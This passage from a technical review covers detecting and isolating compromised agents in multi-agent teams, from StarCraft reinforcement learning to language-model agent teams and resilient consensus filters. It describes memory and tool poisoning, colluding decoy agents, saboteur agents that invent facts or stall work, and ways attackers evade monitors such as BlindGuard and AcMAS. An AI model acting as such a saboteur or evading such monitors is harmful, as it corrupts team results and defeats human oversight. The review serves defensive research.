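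Robust training can lower a team's win rate in battles without an attack, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Based on the win rates in the table, the team trained against one learned attacker does better overall than ordinary QMIX only if Wolfpack attacks occur in more than about 32% of battles. For ROMANCE, the threshold is about 8%. The Wolfpack-trained team has no threshold because it won at least as often as QMIX even without an attack.

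There are two likely reasons why training with brief attacks hurts performance so little. A team that loses control of a unit for a few steps can still win by cooperating, so its agents never learn to avoid one another as the factory agents did. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that weak or random attacks help training by making the team explore. Qu and colleagues likewise found that robust training sometimes improved results in the training environment. But ordinary QMIX already wins nearly every battle on these StarCraft maps, so a harder task might reveal a drop in performance that these maps don't show.

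Too much hostility in training harms even a team that will face attacks. On the map 8m, training against the Wolfpack attack produced the most robust team when the attack hijacked three helpers, but learning deteriorated when it hijacked four. Learning also deteriorated with the large values of $\rho$ and in the factory with only one honest agent.

An agent that cannot tell its partners apart also has to compromise on a single cautious policy, even when they call for different responses. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a merely unskilled partner. For example, it should help a slow robot carry its load but keep its own load away from a hostile robot.

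### Attackers unlike those in training

ROMANCE was meant to prevent teams from overfitting to one attacker, and it succeeded only in part. Its team won 87.5% of battles against evolved attackers of the kind it had trained with, but 59.1% against the Wolfpack attack. On 8m it won only 28.6%. A team trained with random hijacking did about as well against the Wolfpack attack, at 63.5%, so training against evolved attackers gave no extra protection against this new kind of attack.

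ROMANCE's team also does worse when the attacker intervenes more often than in training. The team trained on 2s3z with eight interventions per battle, and its win rate fell from 81.6% to 48.6% with 12 interventions and to 41.5% with 14. That was still far better than ordinary QMIX, which won 2.8% with 14. But a defender who underestimates how many times the attacker can intervene will expect the team to win more often than it does.

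The Wolfpack-trained team has the best record against attacks it had not trained on. However, all three attacks in that comparison take over agents for short periods, whereas the experiment by Lin and colleagues keeps a unit under hostile control for the whole battle. Even strong robust training may not make up for losing a teammate, since the robustly trained three-marine team of Lee, Kang and colleagues still lost most of its battles with one marine disabled.

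### Using values to assign blame

The same value functions might also help to find the traitor. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2020 that agents could identify a malicious teammate by estimating the values of each teammate's actions, but they did not test the idea.

For a plain sum, the calculation is simple. Agent $j$'s shortfall is the difference between its best action and the one it took:

$$\delta_j = \max_{a} Q_j(\tau^j, a) - Q_j(\tau^j, a^j).$$

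The agents' shortfalls add up to the gap between the best predicted team return and the return predicted for the actions taken. If the best predicted return is 13 and one agent's retreat alone lowers the prediction to 9, that agent's shortfall is the full 4.

Unlike a normality score, the shortfall would not count against a replacement robot with unfamiliar habits, as long as those habits work equally well.

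The values are least reliable when a traitor is present. Suppose two robots must lift a crate together for a reward of 10, and lifting alone earns nothing. If all four combinations of lifting and not lifting are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum gives each robot 5 more for lifting than for not lifting. When a traitor refuses to lift, its shortfall is 5, half the real loss. If the honest robot sees this and turns to other work, its shortfall is also 5, so the shortfalls don't distinguish it from the traitor. A team trained to adapt to traitors would produce many such false accusations.

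QMIX adds another difficulty because its mixing network can scale each agent's values differently. A shortfall of 2 for one agent may reduce the team's value more than a shortfall of 5 for another. A monitor could instead replace one agent's action with its best alternative and measure how much the predicted team return rises. But the prediction depends on $\tau^j$, the teammate's own history, which a deployed observer does not have. The observer would have to estimate the teammate's values from its own observations, with the same blind spots as any other behavioural detector.

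The attackers in ROMANCE and the Wolfpack tests would be easy to catch this way, since they force victims to take the actions with the lowest values. An adaptive attacker could avoid detection by choosing actions that the value function mistakenly rates highly, or by waiting to take a single very low-value action until it would decide the battle.

Two tested methods come close to the proposal, but neither lets one teammate judge another from its own view. The detector by Wang, Erfani and colleagues compares an agent's actions with the best ones available, but it does this only for single agents. The failure tracing method by Shefin and colleagues needs information about the whole team.

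RADAR produces a hostile policy for each agent, which could also be used to detect a compromised one. Such a policy is needed to apply Bayes' rule, which turns an agent's observed actions into a belief that it is compromised. Phan and colleagues used the policies only to train and test teams. Computing the belief from them would take fairly little computation, but the result could mislead the team whenever the real traitor behaved differently from the trained one.

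## Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents also work in teams by exchanging text. For example, one agent may plan a program, several may write parts of it and another may test the result. A StarCraft unit has a short list of possible actions, so an observer can assign a probability to each, but a language-model agent can write almost anything, and two honest agents may give the same answer in different words. Unexpected wording is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent is compromised than an unexpected action in StarCraft.

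Checking every message for harmful content also misses some attacks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such teams, describes attacks in which harmless fragments become harmful once the team combines them, and others in which individually true reports lead the team to a false belief.

### Sources and carriers

What one agent writes becomes input to every agent that reads it. An honest agent may accept a false claim from a teammate, reason from it correctly and pass on the conclusion. That agent is then a *carrier* of the falsehood, and its *source* is another agent. The carrier still counts as honest, even though its output is wrong, because its intended policy includes using its teammates' reports. Some malicious messages also take control of the agent that reads them, so that agent becomes compromised too.

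*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that false information can spread from compromised agents to their teammates. The researchers planted false information in the memories of three agents in a team of 50. The attack's success rate was 5.7% after the first round of messages, close to the compromised agents' 6% share of the team. It rose to 20.9% after the third round, although no other agents had been attacked directly. In a team of 20, the rate rose from 15.9% to 29.5%.

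Discussion can also reduce the influence of a falsehood, as it apparently did when groups ranked items for survival on the Moon. It may be less effective against an invented fact that the other agents have no reason to doubt.

### Detectors that compare messages

*G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the team as a graph, with an agent at each node and a link wherever one agent sends messages to another. A graph neural network, which combines information about each node with information about its neighbours, classifies every agent as honest or compromised. The system then cuts the flagged agents' links. The network learns from examples of attacked teams with the compromised members labelled, so the defender needs both the team's messages and a collection of known attacks.

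The tests covered attacks on agents' instructions, tools and memories, in teams whose communication links formed chains, trees, stars or random networks. The agents ran on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

BlindGuard, the detector of Miao and colleagues, needs only recordings of honest teams. A language encoder turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers, and a small network combines this with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team. The result is a vector $z_i$ for each agent. To train the network without real attacks, the researchers add random noise to some of the honest replies' vectors. The network learns to place honest agents close together and the corrupted ones far from them. After deployment, each agent's suspicion score is

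$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The agents least like the rest of the team get the highest scores.

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors on teams running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. Each test had exactly three compromised agents, and each detector flagged the three most suspicious agents. The table averages the results over the four network shapes, with attack success measured after three rounds of messages.

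| Attack and task | G-Safeguard AUC | BlindGuard AUC | Attack success: no defence / G-Safeguard / BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, common-sense questions | 0.997 | 0.789 | 41.9% / 19.1% / 24.9% |
| Instructions, general knowledge | 0.989 | 0.852 | 37.6% / 18.5% / 21.8% |
| Instructions, school mathematics | 0.987 | 0.687 | 11.9% / 5.5% / 7.5% |
| Tools | 0.996 | 0.863 | 44.1% / 6.8% / 14.8% |
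| Memory, poisoned documents | 0.997 | 0.827 | 22.8% / 3.9% / 8.4% |
| Memory, common-sense questions | 0.951 | 0.747 | 24.8% / 5.3% / 8.2% |

G-Safeguard is far better than BlindGuard when it has seen the same kind of attack in training, but loses that advantage when it hasn't. After training on altered instructions, it had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64 against memory attacks, while BlindGuard had 0.73 to 0.79. A defender who can't predict the attack would do better with BlindGuard, but would still miss many compromised agents. BlindGuard's AUC was above 0.80 in only 11 of the 24 combinations of attack and network, although Miao and colleagues describe it as above 0.80 in most cases.

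The trained network also adds less than its design suggests. Comparing the encoder's vectors directly, without the network, lowered the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.70 for altered instructions on the common-sense questions, and only from 0.75 to 0.73 for memory attacks. Much of the detector's performance comes from the fact that a compromised agent's reply usually differs from the other agents' replies.

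That stops being true once the falsehood has spread. Suppose eight agents answer a question, and two replies have similarity 1 if they give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Three compromised agents give a false answer and five honest ones give the right answer. Each compromised agent scores −3/8 and each honest one −5/8, so the compromised agents are the three most suspicious. If two honest agents then adopt the false answer, the five agents giving it score −5/8 each and the three honest agents that are still right score −3/8, so the detector flags those three instead.

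BlindGuard reduces this danger by checking the first replies before agents act on one another's messages. It may still fail if the falsehood reaches several agents at once, for example through a shared document. Yang and colleagues describe newer detectors that trace harmful influence from agent to agent instead of looking only for suspicious individual agents, but they warn that a record of where the harm spread does not prove which message caused it.

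A deployed team would not know that exactly three members were compromised, so Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold on the score. This made little difference in chain and tree networks. But for memory attacks on the common-sense questions, attack success rose from 9.3% to 15.7% in star networks and from 8.7% to 15.0% in random ones.

### Adapted and colluding attackers

To test BlindGuard against an attacker that knows the defence, Miao and colleagues rewrote one of their attacks so that the compromised agents' explanations would sound more like those of honest agents. BlindGuard's average AUC over the four networks was 0.786, compared with 0.789 for the original attack, falling slightly in two networks and rising slightly in the other two. With BlindGuard in place, attack success was 22.8%, compared with 24.9% for the original attack.

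This is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker was weak. The researchers call the strategy "simple", and it consisted of one change made by hand. They didn't train the attacker against the detector's scores, as Kazari and colleagues did, or search for a version that lowered them. The rewritten attack barely moved BlindGuard's score, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker does look normal.

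In the collusion test, one compromised agent behaved conspicuously to draw the detector's attention while its partners acted subtly. Across the chain, star and random networks, the attack success rate after three rounds was 17.3% to 19.3% with BlindGuard, 19.7% to 20.0% with G-Safeguard, and 30.8% to 35.7% with no defence.

The test gave the decoy little chance of helping its partners. The detector flagged three agents and exactly three were compromised, so it could flag the decoy and still flag both partners. If the detector had flagged only one agent, the decoy might have protected both. The colluding agents were also less harmful without a defence, succeeding 35.7% of the time in star networks, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary attack on the same task.

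The later paper *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) presents stronger attacks and suggests that they would do better against teams whose defences, like BlindGuard, depend on numerical representations of text.

### Questioning the agents

A compromised agent can write text that suits its role and still undermine the team's work. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied four such behaviours in teams with one compromised agent each. The agent argued for a worse solution, moved the discussion to a different problem, presented invented facts as common knowledge, or slowed the team down with needless detail.

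The detector AgentXposed combines monitoring with questioning. A language model acting as judge rates each agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty-humility. The judge updates these ratings during the conversation and measures their average change from the starting values. An average change above 1 triggers a round of questions, which the system adapts to the agent's earlier answers. For example, if three ratings move by 2 points, one moves by 1 and two stay the same, the average change is 7/6, which is enough to trigger questioning. The system also compares the agents with one another and identifies the suspect by how much its ratings have changed.

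AgentXposed needs less access than the other detectors. It uses the task, the agents' public roles and their visible messages, and it must be able to question the agents. It does not need their hidden instructions or labelled attacks.

Xie and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini and used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for the evaluation. They tested detection on conversations about MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how many percentage points each behaviour lowered the team's accuracy on those questions, followed by the detector's F1 score. In decentralised teams all agents discuss as equals, in centralised teams a coordinator hands out the work, and in layered teams the agents form a hierarchy.

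| Behaviour | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for an inferior solution | 12 / 0.78 | 14 / 0.78 | 12 / 0.81 |
| Inventing facts | 9 / 0.72 | 6 / 0.71 | 8 / 0.73 |
| Changing the problem | 6 / 0.72 | 8 / 0.73 | 5 / 0.74 |
| Needless delay | 2 / 0.65 | 2 / 0.67 | −3 / 0.70 |

More harmful behaviour was generally easier to detect, as in the StarCraft tests. Detection of two cruder, undisguised attacks reached F1 scores above 0.89 in centralised teams. But this pattern may not hold for other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changing the problem cut a decentralised team's accuracy from 84% to 51%, while arguing for an inferior solution cut it only to 74%. Xie and colleagues did not measure detection on that task.

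Agents that deliberately cause delays hardly affect accuracy, but in decentralised teams they increased the amount of text the models processed on MMLU by 68%, and the detector missed 44% of them. Thoroughness is useful in many roles, so an agent that wastes time on purpose looks much like a careful one.

It is unclear how much the questions contribute, because the main comparison keeps them and replaces HEXACO with two other personality models, which lowers the F1 score in every case. Questions could reveal something that passive observation cannot, since an agent has to produce new text in reply, but a capable saboteur could prepare consistent answers.

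Some lies are easier to expose by testing them. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the compromised agent recommends a software library that does not exist, and the team's program fails when it runs. An agent that tried to install the library first would have found the problem. The survey robots caught false reports in a similar way, by repeating measurements.

When one agent sabotaged a decentralised team by changing the problem, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. Each honest agent that accepts the new problem gives the next one more reason to accept it. However, the experiment did not compare team sizes without a saboteur, so some of the drop may come from larger teams coordinating worse.

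### Reading internal activations

An attack that leaves no obvious trace in an agent's text may still change the computation that produced the text. AcMAS, the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. It uses the final layer's activations at the last word fragment of each reply as a summary of everything the model has processed up to that point.

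The defender first records these activation vectors in honest runs, scales each to length 1 and averages them to get a reference vector $\mu$. An agent with activations $h_i$ then receives the score

$$\delta_i = 1 - \left\langle \frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert},\, \mu \right\rangle .$$

The score grows as the agent's activations point further away from the average activations in honest runs, and the detector flags any agent that scores above 0.12. About 50 honest runs are enough for a good reference average. Each underlying model needs its own reference average because different models arrange their activations differently.

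The researchers tested the detector on five combinations of attack and task, including malicious instructions that closely copied the style of ordinary requests. They ran each combination in *synchronous* teams, where all agents reply in rounds, and in *asynchronous* teams, where each agent acts when its own task is ready, as in many real systems. The main comparison used gpt-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in August 2025. The table shows averages over the five combinations.

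| Detector | Synchronous F1 | Synchronous false positive rate | Asynchronous F1 | Asynchronous false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

AcMAS judges each agent separately, so it works whether or not the others reply at the same time. The graph detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, compare messages within a round and perform far worse in asynchronous teams, which have no rounds. In these teams, BlindGuard flagged 55% of honest agents but only 39% of compromised ones. AcMAS's F1 score there is 0.50 higher than that of G-Safeguard, the better of the two graph detectors. The paper's abstract gives a lead of 0.55 because it compares AcMAS with the two detectors' average, 0.38.

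In synchronous teams, G-Safeguard had an AUC of 0.94 on common-sense questions but an F1 score of only 0.74, so it ranked the agents well but still flagged too many honest ones. AcMAS also raises false alarms. If each judgment of an honest agent has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a team of eight honest agents will set off at least one false alarm in 71% of three-round conversations.

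Activation readings alone do not separate sources from carriers. According to the paper, a malicious message shifts the activations of the agents that receive it, so an honest carrier may cross the threshold too. Checking early also helps here, since the source should deviate before the agents that read its messages.

The price of the method is the access it requires, as the next table shows.

| Detector | What the defender must see | What the defender needs in advance |
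|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | All messages and who sends them to whom | Attacked teams with labelled culprits |
| BlindGuard | All messages and who sends them to whom | Recordings of honest teams |
| AgentXposed | Messages, public roles and answers to questions | A language model to act as judge |
| AcMAS | The internal activations of each model | About 50 honest runs per model |

A company can read the activations of downloadable models that it runs on its own computers, but not those of a model that it rents through another company's interface or an agent that belongs to another organisation. AcMAS is therefore most useful when an outsider's text corrupts the defender's own agents, and least useful when a compromised agent comes from outside.

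The AcMAS paper does not test attackers that try to keep their activations normal, and it lists gradual shifts as an open problem. In synchronous teams, AcMAS updates its reference with the activations of agents it has judged honest, so, as with other adaptive baselines, an attacker that changes slowly could shift the reference. Removing the update would prevent this, but it lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.87 in one test.

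### How often defences face adaptive attackers

Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of language-model teams. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure and only 16 also tested a defence. They recorded each attacker's position, the structure of the team and the measures used, but not whether the attacker adapted to the defence. They therefore give no count of adaptive tests, though at most 16 of the works could have included one. Many detectors, including the four above, were tested in the papers that proposed them.

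*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy and that most published ones leave out the false positive rate, though it doesn't give a number for either finding.

Existing adaptive tests show that attacks can succeed more often when they are optimised against teams that already have a defence. In *ACIArena* (2026), this optimisation raised the success rate from 6.7% to 36.7% in AutoGen, a widely used framework for building such teams. In two other frameworks, the rate rose from 3.3% to 13.3% and from 0% to 10%.

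A defence can still help under these conditions. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested one on medical questions, with both a single model and a team. The defence prevented 71% to 84% of otherwise successful attacks when attackers knew how it worked but did not adjust to its responses. When an attacker revised its text after each answer, the defence prevented 46% to 60%, and the attacker still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

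Attackers also succeed more often when they have more attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), language models attacked single agents and learned from their responses. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9% to 16.8% when the attacker had 15 rounds. Testing these agents with only one attempt per attacker would have made them look almost perfectly safe.

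These three works measure whether attacks succeed, not whether a detector finds the compromised agent, so their figures can't replace adaptive tests of BlindGuard or AcMAS. Success rates are also hard to compare across papers. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations calculated a success rate, but they counted different events, such as a corrupted message in one and a failed run in another.

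Nearly all these evaluations also kept the team's membership fixed. The two exceptions let agents create a few new agents under a single administrator. Detectors that learn what is normal for a team have therefore had little testing in systems where unfamiliar agents join and leave.

### Finding who caused an honest failure

A team can also fail because an honest agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. *Failure attribution* is the task of finding the responsible agent in the record of a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task for language-model teams. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains annotated failures from 127 teams, some designed by hand and others generated by an algorithm.

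Failure attribution methods usually try to find the *mistake step*, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Step accuracy* is the share of failures in which a method picks that step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which the agent acting at the chosen step is the one responsible for the failure.

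This definition separates the source of an error from the agents that pass it on. Suppose a researcher agent reports a wrong date at step 3, a writer uses it at step 5 and a checker approves the text at step 7. The mistake step is step 3. A method that picks step 5 has found an agent that only passed the error on. A method that picks step 1, where the researcher said something correct, is scored as right about the agent but wrong about the step.

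Language models are much better at identifying which agent caused a failure than at finding the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole records from the hand-designed teams and named the right agent in 59.8% of failures and the right step in only 6.9%. These records involve 5.7 agents on average, so random guessing would pick the right agent roughly one time in five. But a model that names the right agent and the wrong step may be blaming the agent that usually makes the most important decisions.

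Newer methods are more accurate. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original benchmark paper reported step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on its two parts. By June 2026, *FALAT* (2026) had reached step accuracies of 46.0% for algorithm-generated teams and 29.1% for hand-designed ones, with agent accuracies of 68.0% and 73.0%. It searches backwards and forwards along the dependencies between steps instead of asking a model to judge the whole record. In August, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported 72.3% agent accuracy and 50.0% step accuracy in its own tests, after filtering out details that distract the judge from the first error.

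At these rates, a team that expelled whichever agent the method blamed would expel the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. The methods are more useful to engineers, who can read the suspect steps and decide for themselves. The methods analyze finished runs that engineers already know have failed, so they cannot warn the team in time.

The benchmark may overstate how well some methods work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor. If mistakes tend to occur early in the record, a method that always picks an early step will score well without analysing what happened. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. It also cites studies arguing that many failures have no single decisive step.

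*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known culprit. These labels are more reliable than a person's judgment after the fact, although the inserted errors may differ from those that agents make naturally. Neither approach tests agents that try to shift the blame to a teammate.

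### Recognising a traitor in conversation

The detectors described so far are separate systems that watch the team. A simpler defence would be for the agents themselves to notice a traitor as they talk. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) tests this with a game based on Mafia. Three of the ten agents are traitors, and each knows who the other traitors are. Each night the traitors eliminate an honest agent, and the next day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. The honest agents win if they remove all the traitors, and the traitors win once they make up at least half of the group.

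Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using the same model for every player in a game.

| Model | Release | Honest agents' votes that named a traitor | Traitors surviving to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 55% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 56% | 33% |

GPT-4o's rate of 10% was worse than chance. At the first vote, each honest agent chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors, so one voting at random would name a traitor 37.5% of the time. If the group removes an honest agent, the chance rises to 50% at the next vote. GPT-4o's lower rate suggests that the conversation misled the honest agents.

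Curvo concludes that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from three models and 30 games, and Curvo calls the results preliminary. The design also can't separate the two abilities, because GPT-4o played both sides. Its traitors may have been unusually persuasive, its honest agents unusually gullible, or both. Pairing GPT-4o traitors with honest DeepSeek-V3 agents, and the reverse, would help distinguish these explanations.

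By December 2026, all three models were two to two and a half years old and several generations behind the best available. Newer models may be better at spotting lies but also at telling them, so the old results don't show which side has gained. The same caution applies to BlindGuard and AgentXposed, whose main tests used GPT-4o-mini. Honest agents should also have an easier time in the game than in ordinary teamwork, because they know from the start that exactly three of their companions are lying. Members of a working team usually have no reason to expect a traitor.

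## Isolation: ignoring, removing or restoring an agent

When a team suspects one of its agents, its responses can range from giving one of that agent's messages less weight to switching the agent off. The table lists these responses from mild to severe, followed by restoration, which undoes them.

| Response | What the team does | What this can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting a message | Gives a report little or no weight | A single false report | Later reports and all physical actions |
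| Dropping a link | Accepts no more messages from the agent | All its direct reports | Falsehoods that teammates pass on, and physical actions |
| Replanning | Gives the agent's tasks to others | Failures that come from relying on it | Obstruction and direct attacks |
| Removal | Switches the agent off or takes it out of the work area | Everything it would do from then on | The effects of what it has already done |
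| Restoration | Repairs the agent and lets it rejoin | A permanent loss of capacity | A second attack through the same weakness |

Ignoring an agent's messages does not stop its physical actions. The Stalker that hid from the battle harmed its team without sending any false reports, so ignoring its messages would not have helped. Likewise, if a traitor blocks the entry path in Phan and colleagues' factory, only removing it can clear the path. A robot can stop listening to a teammate on its own, but it usually can't switch the teammate off, so removal requires an operator or a mechanism that the whole team obeys.

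### Filtering without naming anyone

A team can discount suspicious messages without deciding who is compromised. Suppose a group of drones must agree on an altitude. Ordinarily, each drone repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values. A single drone can then bring all the others to any altitude by holding its own value there.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a filter against this called W-MSR, short for weighted mean subsequence reduced. The designer picks a number $F$, the most compromised neighbours that any honest agent should have to withstand. In every round, each agent sorts the values it receives and discards the $F$ highest of those above its own value and the $F$ lowest of those below it. If fewer than $F$ values lie on one side, it discards all of them. It then takes a weighted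 average of its own value and the rest:

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in J_i[t] \setminus R_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\, x_j[t].$$

Here $J_i$ contains the agent and its neighbours, $R_i$ contains the neighbours whose values it discarded, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1.

Suppose $F = 1$ and a drone at 20 metres receives the values 18, 19, 22, 24 and 90 from its five neighbours. It discards 90 and 18 and averages 20, 19, 22 and 24, which gives 21.25. Without the filter the average would be 32.2. The drone also discards an honest value, 18, but it does not label any neighbour as compromised, and it will accept values from all five in the next round.

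A compromised neighbour could lie more carefully and send 23 instead of 90. The drone would then discard 24 and 18, keep 23 and move to 21. This does limited harm because 23 lies between honest values. The drone can keep a false value above all the honest ones only if it has discarded $F$ others at least as high, which must also be false. It would then have more than $F$ compromised neighbours, contrary to the designer's assumption.

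The filter therefore keeps honest agents within the range of their starting values, but an attacker can still choose where in that range they end up. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1 and put the best-connected one under hostile control. With ordinary averaging, the hostile agent drove the others out of the range and kept them from agreeing. With W-MSR, the others agreed on a value within the range, though the attacker could have steered them to any point between 0 and 1 by starting there and never moving. When LeBlanc and colleagues randomly cut about half the links in nine rounds out of ten, the agents still agreed but took longer.

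When agents are agreeing on an altitude, any value within the range of the honest agents' values may be acceptable. The filter works poorly for reports that only one agent can make. If one robot sees a fire and reports 90 degrees while its neighbours measure 20, the neighbours will discard the only useful reading.

### The network the filter needs

Filtering can also prevent agreement when nobody is compromised. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. Suppose one group starts at 10 metres, the other at 30, and $F = 2$. An agent at 10 receives three values of 10 and two of 30, discards both 30s and stays where it is. Every other agent also discards the two values from the other group, so neither group ever moves. If one agent at 10 had a third link to the other group,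 it would keep one of the 30s and move to 14.

The eight-agent network stays connected after the loss of any four members, which is the condition for identifying two malicious agents when the honest ones know the whole network. Agents that use W-MSR know only their neighbours' values, so they need the network to have a different property. A network is *$r$-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. That member then receives too many outside values for the filter to remove them all.

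A $(2F+1)$-robust network guarantees agreement if each honest agent has at most $F$ compromised neighbours. The extra $F$ allows for outside neighbours that are themselves compromised. A network that isn't $(F+1)$-robust can fail. LeBlanc and colleagues also give an exact condition for at most $F$ compromised agents in the whole network, each sending the same value to all its neighbours. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every member of one group must have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside that group, or at least $F+1$ agents across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. The eight-agent network meets this condition for $F = 1$ but not for $F = 2$.

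These conditions are hard for small teams to meet. If a team is divided into two halves, an agent can have no more outside neighbours than there are agents in the other half, so a $(2F+1)$-robust network needs at least $4F+1$ agents, or five for one traitor and nine for two. Checking a network is also hard because the definition covers every pair of groups, and there are about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents and more than 100 trillion for 30.

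Building a robust network is easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. A designer can start with a small robust team and have each newcomer listen to enough existing members, which means three for $F = 1$ under the exact condition. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) studies how to build robust networks with few links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) reduces the number of links needed by letting agents receive values from beyond their immediate neighbours.

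The designer still has to guess $F$. If the guess is too low, false values get through, and if it is too high, honest agents may ignore each other, as the two groups did. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) lists this guess and overly sparse networks as practical weaknesses of W-MSR. In its simulation of a network where every agent had three neighbours and two agents were malicious, W-MSR was outperformed by a method that keeps agents partly anchored to their starting values, with the strength of the anchor set to its best value. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) returns to detection, and compensates for the errors that faulty agents introduce instead of trimming values.

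Agents can also learn how much weight to give each neighbour, a gradual version of the trust switches of Fung and colleagues. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Agent Resilient Control*, reward agents for getting closer to their neighbours' values, and the agents learn to give suspicious neighbours less weight. The method needs far fewer links than W-MSR and brought six small vehicles to a common speed. The faulty agents in the experiments sent constant or random values. An attacker whose values stayed close to its neighbours' and drifted slowly would probably keep its weight for longer.

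### Filtering what agents learn from each other

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies teams of reinforcement learning agents in which each agent receives a private reward and all try to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent estimates this average and its long-term value, then sends the parameters of both estimates to its neighbours. If agents do not filter the parameters they receive, one selfish agent can make the whole team learn policies that serve only its own goal.

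Trimming each parameter separately, the obvious filter, can fail even in a tiny problem. Figura and colleagues gave three honest agents rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. A fourth agent always sent the same false parameters. With each parameter trimmed separately, the honest agents' estimate of the average reward in the first state rose above 3, the highest reward any of them received.

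Their own method first reduces each neighbour's parameters to a single number, an estimate of how far the neighbour's latest reward differed from its prediction. It then applies W-MSR to these numbers. A compromised agent can therefore influence the update only through one number, however many parameters it sends, and only if W-MSR does not trim that number.

They tested a neural-network version with five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent had to reach its own destination by the shortest path without colliding with the others. They trained the team for 10,000 episodes in each run, with five runs without trimming and five that discarded the highest and lowest values, and averaged each set. The table shows what the honest agents learned.

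| Fifth agent | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Near-optimal policies | Near-optimal policies |
| Greedy: sends its own estimates and ignores everyone else's | Policies that serve the greedy agent | Good policies for the honest team |
| Faulty: always sends the same parameters | Poor policies | Good policies for the honest team |
| Strategic: trains its estimates to harm the others | Policies that minimise their own returns | Near-optimal policies |

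Trimming therefore barely reduced performance when every agent was honest, and it prevented serious harm when one was not. The task suited filtering, though, because each agent had its own destination and a hostile agent could interfere physically only by getting in the way. If two agents had to lift a crate together, correct estimates would not make a hostile agent do its share of the lifting.

The proof covers a version with linear estimates and requires a $(2H+1)$-robust network with at most $H$ compromised agents. Every agent must observe the full state and everyone's actions, which most field robots can't do. The compromised agents' policies must also eventually converge. Under these conditions, the honest agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum, given what the compromised agents do. If all honest agents receive the same reward, as they do in ordinary cooperative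 teams, false messages cannot distort their estimates in the long run.

*An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL* (Sarkar, 2023) adds similar trimming to another learning algorithm but leaves the convergence proof to later work and reports no experiments.

### Choosing the most central proposal

Trimming needs values that can be sorted, and a list of thousands of network parameters has no natural order. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, instead let each agent adopt the *medoid* of its own and its neighbours' parameters. This is the proposal with the smallest total distance to all the others:

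$$\text{Med}(X) = \arg\min_{y \in X} \sum_{j} \lVert x_j - y \rVert .$$

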